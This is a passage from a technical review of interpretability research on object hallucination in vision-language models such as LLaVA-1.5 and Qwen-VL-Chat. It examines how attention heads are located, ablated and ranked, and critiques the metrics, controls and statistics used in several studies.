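Yang and colleagues suggest that hallucination heads attend so strongly to text because the base language model did. To test this, they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its base model, Vicuna-7B, the same question and caption, with a placeholder for the image in Vicuna's input, and compared how each head attended within the generated text in the two models. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top comparison head. Between MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama-2-7B, it was 0.93 for the top hallucination head and 0.59 for the top comparison head.

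Sun and colleagues made the same comparison between LLaVA and Vicuna for their groups of heads and found similarities of 0.81 and 0.69. This difference is in the same direction as the one between Yang and colleagues' two top heads, but only about half as large.

These similarities are hard to judge without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so two heads can have a fairly high similarity even if they favour different words. For example, two heads that put weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the same three words have a similarity of 0.80. Comparing each LLaVA head with *other* heads in Vicuna would show how much similarity to expect between unrelated heads.

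The comparison with Vicuna may also partly measure text bias a second time. A head that learned to use the image had to change its attention during training, which could also alter how it attends to text, while a head that kept attending to text needed to change less. This could explain why the heads with more image attention resemble Vicuna less.

Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5-7B's instruction tuning, its second training stage. They tracked how far each head's attention moved from its starting point using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Over about 5,000 training steps, the top three hallucination heads, which they call "lazy", changed noticeably more slowly than the top three comparison heads.

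The slow change in attention is consistent with inheritance from Vicuna, but attention only determines where a head copies from. Training on images could leave a head's attention almost unchanged while changing its value and output matrices, and therefore what it adds to the running sum. A head could therefore keep its attention from Vicuna and begin to promote absent objects only after that training.

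All of these comparisons rest on few heads. The similarities of 0.84 and 0.63 come from one head each, as do those of 0.93 and 0.59, and the training curves come from three heads of each kind. If similarity to the base model varied between heads with a standard deviation of 0.15 and were unrelated to hallucination, two heads picked at random would differ by at least 0.21, the gap that Yang and colleagues found in LLaVA, about a third of the time. The group result is stronger evidence, because if Sun and colleagues averaged over 20 heads in each group, a gap of at least 0.12 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time under the same assumptions.

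The false-count heads suggest that a head's attention can change even if its effect persists. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are both built on Qwen2-7B, and the same head is the most influential in both, but it attends almost entirely to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision and partly to image tokens in Qwen2-VL. Differences in how the models encode images could explain some of this, but in at least one of the models, the head must attend differently from the original head in Qwen2-7B whenever an image is present.

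## Does attention to text cause the hallucination or only accompany it?

Hallucination heads attend to text far more than to the image, but that doesn't show that what they copy from the text produces the false word. Ablating a whole head can't settle this, because it removes what the head takes from the text and from the image together. The two can be separated, though, since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token. Leaving aside the system tokens, researchers can split the sum and scale each part by its own factor:

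edited output = a · (text part) + b · (image part)

With a = b = 0, this is whole-head ablation. With a = 0 and b = 1, only the text part is gone, and with b above 1 the image part counts for more than usual. Here are three invented heads in the park example, with each part's direct contribution to the logit lead of "bench" over "tree":

| Head | Text part | Image part | Change in lead, whole head ablated | Change in lead, text part removed | Change in lead, image part doubled |
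|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| C | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Ablation gives all three heads the same score. If head C put 80% of its attention on text, its text attention would accompany the hallucination without causing it.

The effect of scaling a head's attention weights depends on whether researchers do it before or after the softmax. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on text, 0.2 on the image and 0.2 on system tokens. Setting the text weights to zero after the softmax leaves the image weight at 0.2. Excluding the text tokens before the softmax raises the image weight to 0.5, because the remaining weights must sum to one, so this edit changes attention to both the text and the image.

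### Less text or more image

Yang and colleagues scaled text attention and image attention separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B, apparently after the softmax. They multiplied text attention by factors from 1 down to 0, or image attention by factors from 1 up to 3.5, while the model described 500 random images from COCO's validation set. Lowering text attention in the hallucination heads clearly reduced CHAIRi, the share of object mentions that are false. The same change in random heads had much less effect, and raising image attention had no useful effect. They show these results only as curves.

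Setting text attention to zero made the captions worse as measured by BLEU, which compares their word sequences with those in reference captions. The loss was at most about one point on a score of roughly 18, but it suggests that these heads' attention to text is also useful. In later experiments, Yang and colleagues therefore set a head's text attention to zero only at tokens where it exceeded a threshold, which was 0.4 in LLaVA.

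This is evidence that the text part has an effect, but two features of the design weaken it. First, Yang and colleagues had selected these heads because ablating them lowered the probability of false words. The heads attend about five times as much to text as to the image, so removing the text part may remove most of their output and nearly repeat the ablation. Removing only the image part of the same heads would have been a useful comparison, but Yang and colleagues only increased image attention. Second, random heads attend less to text, so scaling down their text attention by the same factor removes less from them. A stricter control would use heads that attend just as heavily to text but don't influence hallucination, like the one Yang and colleagues found in layer 31.

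The null result for the image is hard to interpret too. These heads give the image so little attention that multiplying image attention by 3.5 adds only about half as much as setting text attention to zero removes. The image parts may also have different effects in different heads, as in heads A and B, so that strengthening them prevents some false words and causes others.

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from changing attention more broadly, apparently in all heads rather than a selected few. Increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination but shortened the captions, while increasing attention to the text lengthened them and increased hallucination. The paper's measure averages +1 for each caption whose CHAIR score falls and −1 for every other caption, so it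 shows how often an edit helps but not by how much. Shorter captions also tend to have better CHAIR scores anyway.

Caption length probably isn't the whole explanation. Two studies tested PAI, a method that strengthens attention to the image, on Qwen-VL-Chat. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, CHAIRs fell from 43.4% to 17.2%, but the average caption shrank from 98 tokens to 37. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 50.2% to 37.2% with slightly longer captions than before. So image attention may well matter across the network even if strengthening it in 20 text-heavy heads does nothing.

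### Can image features stand in for text features?

Yang and colleagues explain the null result differently. They suggest that the vectors of text tokens span directions that image vectors cannot represent, so changing the weights on image tokens can't compensate for what the text contributes. To test this, they put the text vectors in the columns of a matrix T and the image vectors in the columns of a matrix V, and calculated

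‖ T(TᵀT)⁻¹TᵀV ‖ = 3636.3

‖ V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀT ‖ = 15688.5

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They call these "projection distances" and conclude from the larger number that image features can't represent some text directions.

The formulas don't support that. V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the image vectors, so 15688.5 is the size of the part of the text that image features *can* represent. The part they can't represent is what remains after subtracting the projection, and its size follows from Pythagoras:

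‖remainder‖² = ‖T‖² − ‖projection‖²

Yang and colleagues don't give ‖T‖, and their printed result is compatible with a value of either 16,000 or 30,000. At 16,000, the remainder would be about 3,100, and image features would capture most of the text. At 30,000, the remainder would be about 25,600, and image features would miss most of the text.

Comparing the two numbers doesn't help, because a ratio of 4.3 could mean only that the text vectors are 4.3 times as long as the image vectors. For vectors in random directions, the expected size of the projection is about √(number of text tokens · number of image tokens / dimensions) times the typical length of the vectors being projected, and the square root is the same in both cases. The researchers may have calculated the remainder and printed the wrong formula, but they would still need to compare the remainder with ‖T‖.

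The null result doesn't require this explanation. Scaling image attention multiplies the image part by a single number and leaves the text part unchanged. Suppose the text part adds 0.5 to the lead of "bench" and the image part subtracts 0.1. The image part would have to be multiplied by 5 to cancel the text part, whatever directions the image vectors span, and Yang and colleagues tried factors only up to 3.5.

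### Measuring both parts at every word

Cheng and colleagues estimated the effects of the text part and image part of each head separately at every generated token. Their text part covers everything outside the image. With L as a score for the model's current choice, the effects are

text effect = L − L(text part removed)

image effect = L − L(image part removed)

For captions, L is the log probability of the current token. For yes-or-no questions, it is log P(yes) − log P(no). Cheng and colleagues estimate the effects for all heads together by multiplying each part by the gradient of L, much as attribution patching does. This takes one forward pass and one gradient calculation per token.

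They checked the estimates by removing the image and text parts of 32 heads on each of 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE. Half of the heads were the kind their method tends to select, where the text effect is much larger than the image effect, and half were random. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.90 for image parts and 0.86 for text parts. For random heads alone, it was 0.78 and 0.70. The estimated signs of both effects were correct in 87% of cases. That is accurate enough to find heads whose image and text parts have opposite effects, at least for yes-or-no answers, but the check didn't include captions.

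Cheng and colleagues also compared the estimates with attention. A head's image attention had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the size of its image effect, but it didn't predict the direction. The image part lowered L in 50.3% of cases overall and in 51.5% of cases among the 10% of heads with the most image attention. Attention is therefore a poor guide to what a head contributes. Cheng and colleagues also present this result as evidence that visual content can often be harmful. It doesn't show that the image misleads the model, because half of the POPE questions ask about absent objects, where accurate visual information *should* lower the score for "yes".

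They then used the estimates to edit the model as it generated text. At each token, they looked for heads whose text and image parts had opposite effects, selected those with the smallest share of the total effect coming from the image, and scaled down only their text parts. If the text part supported the current choice and the image part opposed it, they multiplied the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. In the reverse case, the factor was between 0.5 and 1.

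In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. The captions became slightly longer (98 tokens instead of 93) and still mentioned about 77% of the real objects, so shorter or less complete captions don't explain the drop. In Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIRs fell from 50.2% to 32.4%, and the captions mentioned more of the real objects. This is better evidence than whole-head ablation that the text contribution affects hallucination, because the edit leaves the image contribution alone.

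The reason it works is less clear. Cheng and colleagues describe heads whose text part supports a word against the image as the "hallucination hallmark". If those heads caused most of the errors, editing them should account for most of the improvement. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when they edited only one kind of head:

| Edited heads | CHAIRs | Accuracy on POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 81.4% |
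| Text supports the choice, image opposes it | 34.7% | 87.5% |
| Text opposes the choice, image supports it | 35.2% | 87.3% |
| Both kinds | 34.2% | 87.7% |

Either edit alone gives about 95% of the improvement. This is especially puzzling for captions when the text part *opposes* the current word. Weakening it should make that word more likely, so a model that always picks the most likely word should rarely pick a different one. The edit could still help by changing later words, which are computed partly from the altered vectors, or the estimates could be less accurate for captions than for POPE. Alternatively, weakening the text part of almost any text-dominated head may help, whether or not it conflicts with the image. Scaling down the text parts of random text-dominated heads at the same tokens would test this.

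Cheng and colleagues expect the method to fail when the text and image parts share a mistake. If the model mistakes a shadow for a bench and the caption has already mentioned a park, both parts may support "bench", and the edit would leave the head unchanged.

### The answer format changes the route

Attention to text can also pass on visual information that the words of a question have already absorbed. *Intervene-All-Paths* tested how much this matters by blocking two of its three routes, one at a time, in all heads.

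They first blocked the answer's tokens from attending to the image but let the prompt's tokens attend to it. In a separate test on POPE, they blocked the prompt's tokens instead and let the answer's tokens attend to the image. The POPE column gives the range of changes across the benchmark's three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen.

| Model | Blocked route | POPE accuracy | CHAIRi |
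|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image to answer | −1.9 to −1.2 points | 14.6% → 32.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image to prompt | −35.9 to −32.0 points | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | image to answer | −1.1 to +0.4 points | 13.5% → 48.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | image to prompt | −35.0 to −29.9 points | – |

For yes-or-no questions, the model seems to gather nearly all the visual evidence at the question's words and then read it from there. Without that route, accuracy drops to chance, about 50%. Heavy attention to text at the last position is therefore not evidence that the model is ignoring the image.

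When the model writes captions, it relies much more on attending to the image while generating. But even when LLaVA's answer tokens couldn't attend to the image at all, about two thirds of the objects it mentioned were in the image. Some would be correct by chance, since people and chairs are common, but the prompt's text tokens probably pass on a good deal of visual information in captioning too.

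The answer format also changes which heads rank highest. To find what they call text-to-text heads, the researchers added each head's output alone to the running sum that enters its layer and measured how far this raised the log probability of a token:

score = log P(token | sum + head's output) − log P(token | sum)

They averaged this separately over correct and wrong tokens and took the difference. In LLaVA, the rankings from two sets of POPE questions had a correlation of 0.82, or 0.84 when the second set used images from another collection. When they turned the questions into multiple choice, the correlation fell to 0.12. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation between rankings from yes-or-no questions and from captions was −0.01.

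These correlations are weaker evidence about routes than the blocking tests. The score uses a head's whole output, so a "text-to-text" head could get its information from the image. The score also measures support for "yes" or "no" in a yes-or-no question but for words like "bench" in a caption, and different heads could write these words even if the underlying mistake were the same.

*Intervene-All-Paths* also includes a direct test of text attention in different formats, because its researchers reran Yang and colleagues' edit, which sets text attention to zero in the hallucination heads whenever it exceeds the threshold. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report these results:

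| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, CHAIRs | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| Captions, CHAIRi | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Multiple choice, accuracy on random objects | 72.8% | 78.5% |
| Multiple choice, accuracy on likely but absent objects | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Yes or no, accuracy on random objects | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| Yes or no, accuracy on likely but absent objects | 80.9% | 80.9% |

The edit halved CHAIRi in captions and helped with multiple-choice questions, but made no difference to yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no answers may depend on different heads from those that Yang and colleagues found in captions. Or the edit may rarely have taken effect, because a short question gives a head little text to attend to, which could have kept its text attention below the threshold. The null result therefore doesn't show that text contributions are harmless in yes-or-no questions. When Cheng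 and colleagues chose heads separately for each answer, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.0 points.

### Copying from text is not the same as ignoring the image

The best evidence that attention to text causes hallucination comes from captioning. Two groups found that LLaVA-1.5-7B names fewer absent objects when text attention is removed from its hallucination heads, and Cheng and colleagues got a similar improvement in two models by weakening only the text parts of heads. So what some heads copy from text probably helps produce the false words. Nobody has shown that text attention is what distinguishes these heads from others, because that would require comparisons with heads that attend as much to text and with the image parts of the same heads.

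None of these experiments establishes Yang and colleagues' further suggestion that these heads make the model rely on its internal knowledge instead of the image. The text part may include a visual mistake. For example, a shadow may look like a bench, and an earlier head may have copied that resemblance to the word "tree". Removing the text part would then prevent the hallucination, just as it would if the word "bench" had come from an association between parks and benches.

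Patching could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could run the same caption with a photograph that lacks the shadow, then insert only the text part of the later head's output from that run into the original run. If "bench" became less likely, the text part had been carrying information from the original image. If nothing changed, the words themselves were making "bench" more likely.

For yes-or-no questions, attention to text is not simply a cause of hallucination, because the model also needs it to read the visual evidence. For multiple-choice questions, the only evidence is the one improvement. When a question has a false premise, such as "What colour is the bench?" when the image has no bench, the false object enters through the text, so its influence must pass through attention to text somewhere in the network. But Jiang and colleagues patched and ablated whole heads, so their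 results don't show whether the heads that drive the hallucination copy the false word themselves or respond to changes made by earlier heads.

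## How much does the ranking of heads depend on the metric?

To rank a model's heads, researchers have to choose an outcome (how to express the effect on the answer), a comparison (false words alone, or false words minus correct ones), a replacement for the head's output, and a sample of images and prompts. Studies of hallucination have made these choices differently:

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Replacement | Sample |
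|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | probability | correct object words | zero | captions of 1,500 images |
| Sandhu and colleagues | log probability | none | ablation | captions of COCO images |
| Jiang and colleagues | log probability | true answer to the same question | output on a neutral question | 256 questions with a false premise |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | share of responses that switch to the true count | none | average over token positions | prompts with a false count |

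When two of these studies find different heads, it is hard to tell which difference in their methods is responsible. For example, the heads that Sandhu and colleagues selected are spread over more layers than those of Yang and colleagues. The cause could be the missing subtraction, the use of log probabilities or the attention-based shortlist that supplied many of the candidates.

### Three checks on one model

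Yang and colleagues changed one choice at a time and recomputed the contrastive influence scores of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Original choice | Alternative | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Log probability | 0.89 |
| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | 0.96 |
| 1,000 images | 500 images | 0.93 |

They conclude that their approach is not very sensitive to these choices. Their text describes the first two correlations as Pearson, which compares the scores themselves, but their plots label them as Spearman, which compares only the ranks. The labels are probably right, since they appear next to the numbers.

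The correlation of 0.93 may overstate how similar the ranking would be on new images. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the 500 images were among the 1,000. If they were, half of the 1,000 images were used in both rankings, and the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the scores were pure noise. A correlation of 0.93 would then correspond to roughly 0.73 between rankings from two separate sets of 500 images. The main ranking uses 1,500 images, and for two separate sets of that size the correlation would be roughly 0.89, which is still fairly high.

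The figure of 0.96 may also depend on the subtraction. Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the part that is the same on every input. Much of that constant part probably supports correct and false words alike, so it cancels when researchers subtract the head's influence on one from its influence on the other. Without the subtraction, influence scores might agree less well between the two kinds of ablation.

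### A high correlation can hide a different top group

Yang and colleagues edited only the 20 highest-ranked heads, but a correlation over 1,024 heads mostly reflects the other 1,004. The Spearman correlation between two rankings of n heads is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a head's two ranks. Suppose there are ten heads, and a new measure exchanges ranks 1 and 3 and ranks 2 and 4. Four heads have moved by two places each, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. The top two heads by the old measure and the top two by the new one have no head in common.

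When there are more heads, the correlation is even less informative about the top of the ranking. If the heads ranked 1 to 20 out of 1,024 swapped places with those ranked 21 to 40, the top 20 would be completely different, but the correlation would still be 0.9999.

That is the worst case, and real rankings probably agree more at the top. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.89 would mean about 11 or 12 shared heads in the top 20, and 0.96 would mean about 15. The overlap could be higher if a few heads have extreme scores on every metric. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the top 20 heads stayed the same, which would be more useful than the correlation.

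### Plain and contrastive scores

The choice of comparison made a large difference. Yang and colleagues selected the top 20 heads once by contrastive influence score and once by plain influence score, which measures only the effect on hallucinated words. In both cases, they then set a head's text attention to zero whenever it exceeded the threshold. The model wrote captions for COCO images:

| Heads edited | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
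|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| Top 20 by plain score | 41.8% | 11.0% |
| Top 20 by contrastive score | 29.6% | 8.8% |

Editing the heads on the plain list lowered CHAIRs by 10 points, and editing those on the contrastive list lowered it by 22. (The paper's main results give the same CHAIRs for the same edit, but a CHAIRi of 8.0% instead of 8.8%.) The two lists must therefore differ considerably, although Yang and colleagues don't report how many heads they share.

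The plain list contains the heads that most lower the probability of false words when ablated one at a time. Yet editing these heads prevented fewer hallucinations. One explanation is that many of them support object words in general, so weakening them also lowers the probability of the correct words that would replace the false ones.

Another explanation is that the edit suits the contrastive list better, because it changes only text attention, and only above the threshold of 0.4. A head that strongly supports "bench" by copying from the image could rank high on the plain list, but the edit would rarely affect it. The contrastive score may also favour heads that copy from earlier words. Completely ablating the heads on each list would show whether the contrastive heads still do better when the edit no longer depends on text attention. Without that test, the result is good evidence that contrastive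 scores are better for choosing where to reduce text attention, but weaker evidence that they are better for finding the heads behind hallucination.

### Confident and uncertain words

How far a difference in confidence between correct and false words distorts the contrastive score depends on the outcome. Suppose the model gives a correct word a probability of 0.9 and a false word a probability of 0.4, and one head adds 1 to the logit of each. Treating all other tokens as a single rival, removing the head has these effects:

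| Measure | Fall for the correct word | Fall for the false word | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Log probability | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The head does the same thing to both words, but by the first two measures it looks like a hallucination head. For a small push of size a on the logit, the approximate effects on a word with probability p are

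change in probability ≈ a · p(1 − p)

change in log probability ≈ a · (1 − p)

The effect on probability is largest for words with a probability of 0.5 and shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, while the effect on log probability keeps growing as the word becomes less likely. The two measures can therefore give the same head scores with opposite signs. If the correct word has a probability of 0.7 and the false word 0.2, removing the head lowers their probabilities by 0.24 and 0.12, for a contrastive score of −0.12. It lowers their log probabilities by 0.42 and 0.86, for a score of +0.45.

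In the case with 0.9 and 0.4, a head that adds more to both logits also gets a higher contrastive score. Heads with a strong general effect would then rise in the ranking, which the subtraction is meant to prevent. The correlation of 0.89 between the two measures doesn't rule this out, because probability and log probability could both inflate the scores of the same general-purpose heads.

Researchers could control for this by comparing each hallucinated word only with correct words to which the intact model gave a similar probability. If both words start at 0.4, removing the head lowers each probability by 0.20, so the head's score is zero. They could also match words by position in the caption. But many correct words with high probabilities and hallucinated words with low ones would have no match, so the score would describe a narrower set of words.

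A simpler option is to measure log odds:

log odds = log P(word) − log(1 − P(word))

The log odds compare the word's probability with that of all other tokens combined. If a head adds 1 to the word's logit and nothing to the others, removing the head lowers the log odds by exactly 1, whatever the word's original probability. Subtracting the effect on correct words from the effect on hallucinated words would then give zero for a head that raises the logits of both equally. But if the head also changes the logits of other tokens, its effect again depends on which tokens compete with the word, so log odds only reduce the problem.

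### Probability can miss heads that resist

Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in text models. Earlier work on the sentences about Mary and John had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda tried to find these heads by patching, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

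When they measured probability, they missed one of the two harmful heads. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the comparison run, so no head could lower it by more than that. The missed head's effect was −0.022, short of the −0.027 threshold for detecting a harmful head. They detected both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' logits instead. In another test, they replaced all the names in the comparison sentence with unrelated ones, which left the correct name with a probability of about 0.0005. They then detected neither head by probability but still detected both by logit difference.

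The same limit applies at the top of the scale, where it affects resisting heads in captions. Suppose "bench" has a probability of 0.95, one head adds 1 to its logit and another subtracts 1. Removing the driving head lowers the probability by 0.075, while removing the resisting head raises it by only 0.031, because a probability can't exceed 1. Log probability has the same ceiling, so for words the model is confident about, both measures make resisting heads look weaker than driving heads of equal strength. Jiang and colleagues used the log probability of the false answer minus that of the true one, which has no such limit, so their comparison of driving and resisting heads is more trustworthy in this respect than one based on the probability of the false word alone.

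The measure can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in a larger version of GPT-2 at each token of a subject's name while the model recalled a fact about that subject. The total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude much more readily that the model recalls the fact at the last token of the name.

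Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Another reason they give is that subtracting one name's logit from another's cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names. Logit difference is harder to apply to captions, which have no obvious second answer. After "behind it is a", the most likely alternative to "bench" might be "fence", which is in the image, but it could also be another absent object or an adjective such as "small". Researchers could subtract the effects on correct words, as Yang and colleagues do, to correct for heads that support all object words, and also measure effects in logits or log odds to correct for differences in confidence.

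However, when Zhang and Nanda used the same comparison sentences, they found the same number of heads with probability as with logit difference in most of the groups they looked for. The choice of metric mattered most for harmful heads.

### The replacement changes the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at a different kind of score. A circuit is a set of components, and connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's original logit lead remains:

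faithfulness = lead with everything else ablated / lead of the intact model

The circuit that earlier researchers found for the sentences about Mary and John kept 87% of the lead. Miller and colleagues retested it in several reasonable ways. This percentage rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they replaced the ablated outputs with outputs from another sentence instead of averages. It also fell when they ablated the components outside the circuit at all token positions, ignoring the positions where each circuit component was supposed to act. In the version that best matched the original description of the circuit, the median was well above 100%.

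Even the order of averaging affected the circuit's scores. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the leads first and then divided.

Suppose the intact model's lead is 10 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the ablated model's leads are 5 and 0.3. Dividing the ablated model's average lead by the intact model's gives 2.65/5.05, or 52%. Dividing the leads for each sentence and then averaging the ratios gives (50% + 300%)/2, or 175%.

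Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from a known program, where researchers can say exactly which connections matter. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as essential, but it counts as irrelevant if its value is instead replaced with the one from another input of the same length, because nothing changes. They argue that neither answer is wrong, because the choice of replacement value partly defines the task.

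In a caption, some head may signal after "behind it is a" that a noun should follow. Zero ablation would remove this signal and count the head as a cause of "bench". Replacing the head's output with its average over positions just before nouns would preserve the signal and give the head a score near zero. The head belongs on the list if the question is why the model names any object here, but not if the question is why it names a bench in particular.

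### One head at a time or many at once

Another choice is whether to leave the other heads intact. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that ablates a random 75% of all heads, records a normalised logit for the answer, and repeats this 10,000 times for each sample. It then fits a linear model:

predicted logit = b + Σ xₙθₙ

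where xₙ is 1 if head n is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient θₙ is the head's score, and the fitting procedure pushes small coefficients towards zero.

These scores can differ greatly from those of single ablations. Suppose two heads can each add 1 to the logit of "bench", but the second adds nothing if the first has already done so. In another pair, the heads add 1 only if both are intact. If each head is missing 75% of the time, and ignoring the push towards zero, the scores are:

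| Pair | Score of each head, ablated alone | Score of each head, from random ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both heads are necessary | 1 | 0.25 |

The order reverses between single and random ablation. Single ablation measures what a head contributes to the working model, but it misses heads that have a backup. Random ablation reveals these heads, but it removes most of the model's attention heads, so the model may no longer behave normally.

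### How much the sample matters

Work on text models suggests that gradient-based rankings can change considerably with the sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

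Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two lists of 20 heads with that index would share about 14. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8, which would require two lists of 20 to share at least 18.

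For comparison, Jiang and colleagues split their questions into two halves and listed the heads they found in each. The lists overlapped by 80% for driving heads and 65% for resisting heads, which correspond to indices of about 0.67 and 0.48. Both are below 0.8, but that standard is for repeated draws from a full dataset, and each list came from only half of the questions.

Settings mattered even more than data in some of the tests by Méloux and colleagues. In a model with 1 billion parameters, they changed the replacement and how they combined scores over inputs, and the circuits from the two settings had a Jaccard index of 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared about three. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, which limited it to at most 0.36. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors on 19% and 20% of inputs.

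These results don't carry over directly to the heads of LLaVA. The tasks were simple and text-only, most of the tests relied on gradient estimates, and the circuits consisted of a few connections chosen from a very large number. Yang and colleagues used exact ablation and averaged over many words, which removes much of the variation. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of false words by 0.020 on average and that of correct words by 0.015, with standard deviations as large as the averages. With 1,000 false words and 6,500 correct ones, the contrastive score is 0.005 with a standard error of about 0.0007. That is precise enough to distinguish the head from one with no effect, but not from a neighbour in the ranking with a score of 0.0048. Sampling error is therefore more likely to change which heads come 15th to 30th than to replace the whole list. (The true error would be somewhat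 larger, because words in the same caption aren't independent.)

Better estimates can reduce the variation. A common refinement of attribution patching moves the input in small steps from the comparison to the original, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the component's output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies each gradient by the change in the output during that step and adds the results. If an output rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 11, the usual method gives 1.0 · (1 + 11)/2 = 6, while the paper's method gives 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 11 = 2. Circuits found from separate samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped at least as much with the paper's method as with the usual one, and often more.

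*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image models, including CLIP, become steadily more stable as the number of samples grows.

The effect of the prompt's wording is harder to remove by averaging. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a grammar task, the circuits from GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between groups. Méloux and colleagues found much more overlap between circuits from paraphrased prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. The main searches for hallucination heads in captions used a single instruction (Yang and colleagues used "Please describe the image in detail"), so it is unclear whether "What do you see?" would lead to the same heads.

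### Different lists can have the same effect

A different list of heads doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five text models copy a repeated sequence, using rare tokens in some tests and common ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits, which differed between rare and common tokens and even between repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency. But circuits found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

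To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In those models, the circuits for the two cues differed in structure and function.

The heads that cause hallucination could be interchangeable in the same way. If 40 heads all carry the association between parks and benches, two measures might select different sets of 20, and editing either set might prevent the same errors. Comparing the effects of editing each list would show whether the differences between them matter. They do matter for plain and contrastive scores, at least when editing text attention, since CHAIRs fell to 41.8% with one list and 29.6% with the other. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison for probability and log probability, or for zero and mean ablation.

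### What nobody has tested on hallucination

No published study appears to have systematically varied the outcome, comparison, replacement and sample when ranking the heads behind object hallucination. Yang and colleagues came closest with their checks, but they tested one model and reported correlations over all heads. Kadir and Sonntag tested token positions, but they ranked heads by attention rather than by their effect on hallucinated words.

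Part of this test would need almost no extra computation, because each ablation run already produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can use the same runs to calculate the effect on probability, log probability, log odds and logit lead, and can match words by confidence and position afterwards. Only a new replacement or a new prompt requires more passes through the network. The most informative results would be the number of heads that stay in the top 20 under each measure and the hallucination rate after ablating each measure's top 20.

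## Does removing the located heads reduce hallucination more than removing others?

Yang et al. and Sandhu et al. both found that editing the located heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces hallucination in free captions much more than editing random heads. However, Yang et al. may have trained the two sets of heads differently, and much of the reduction in Sandhu et al. seems to come from shorter captions. Both groups edited the heads instead of removing them, so neither study shows how removing whole heads would affect free captions.

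### What a fair test needs

Researchers compute influence scores on fixed captions, so an edit that does well by that measure may not reduce hallucination when the model generates its own text.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained small edits to particular heads in Alpaca-7B, a text-only model, to make it more truthful. Editing the heads they had located beforehand was slightly better than editing random heads at shifting probability towards true answers from a fixed list, but no better at making the model's own answers truthful.

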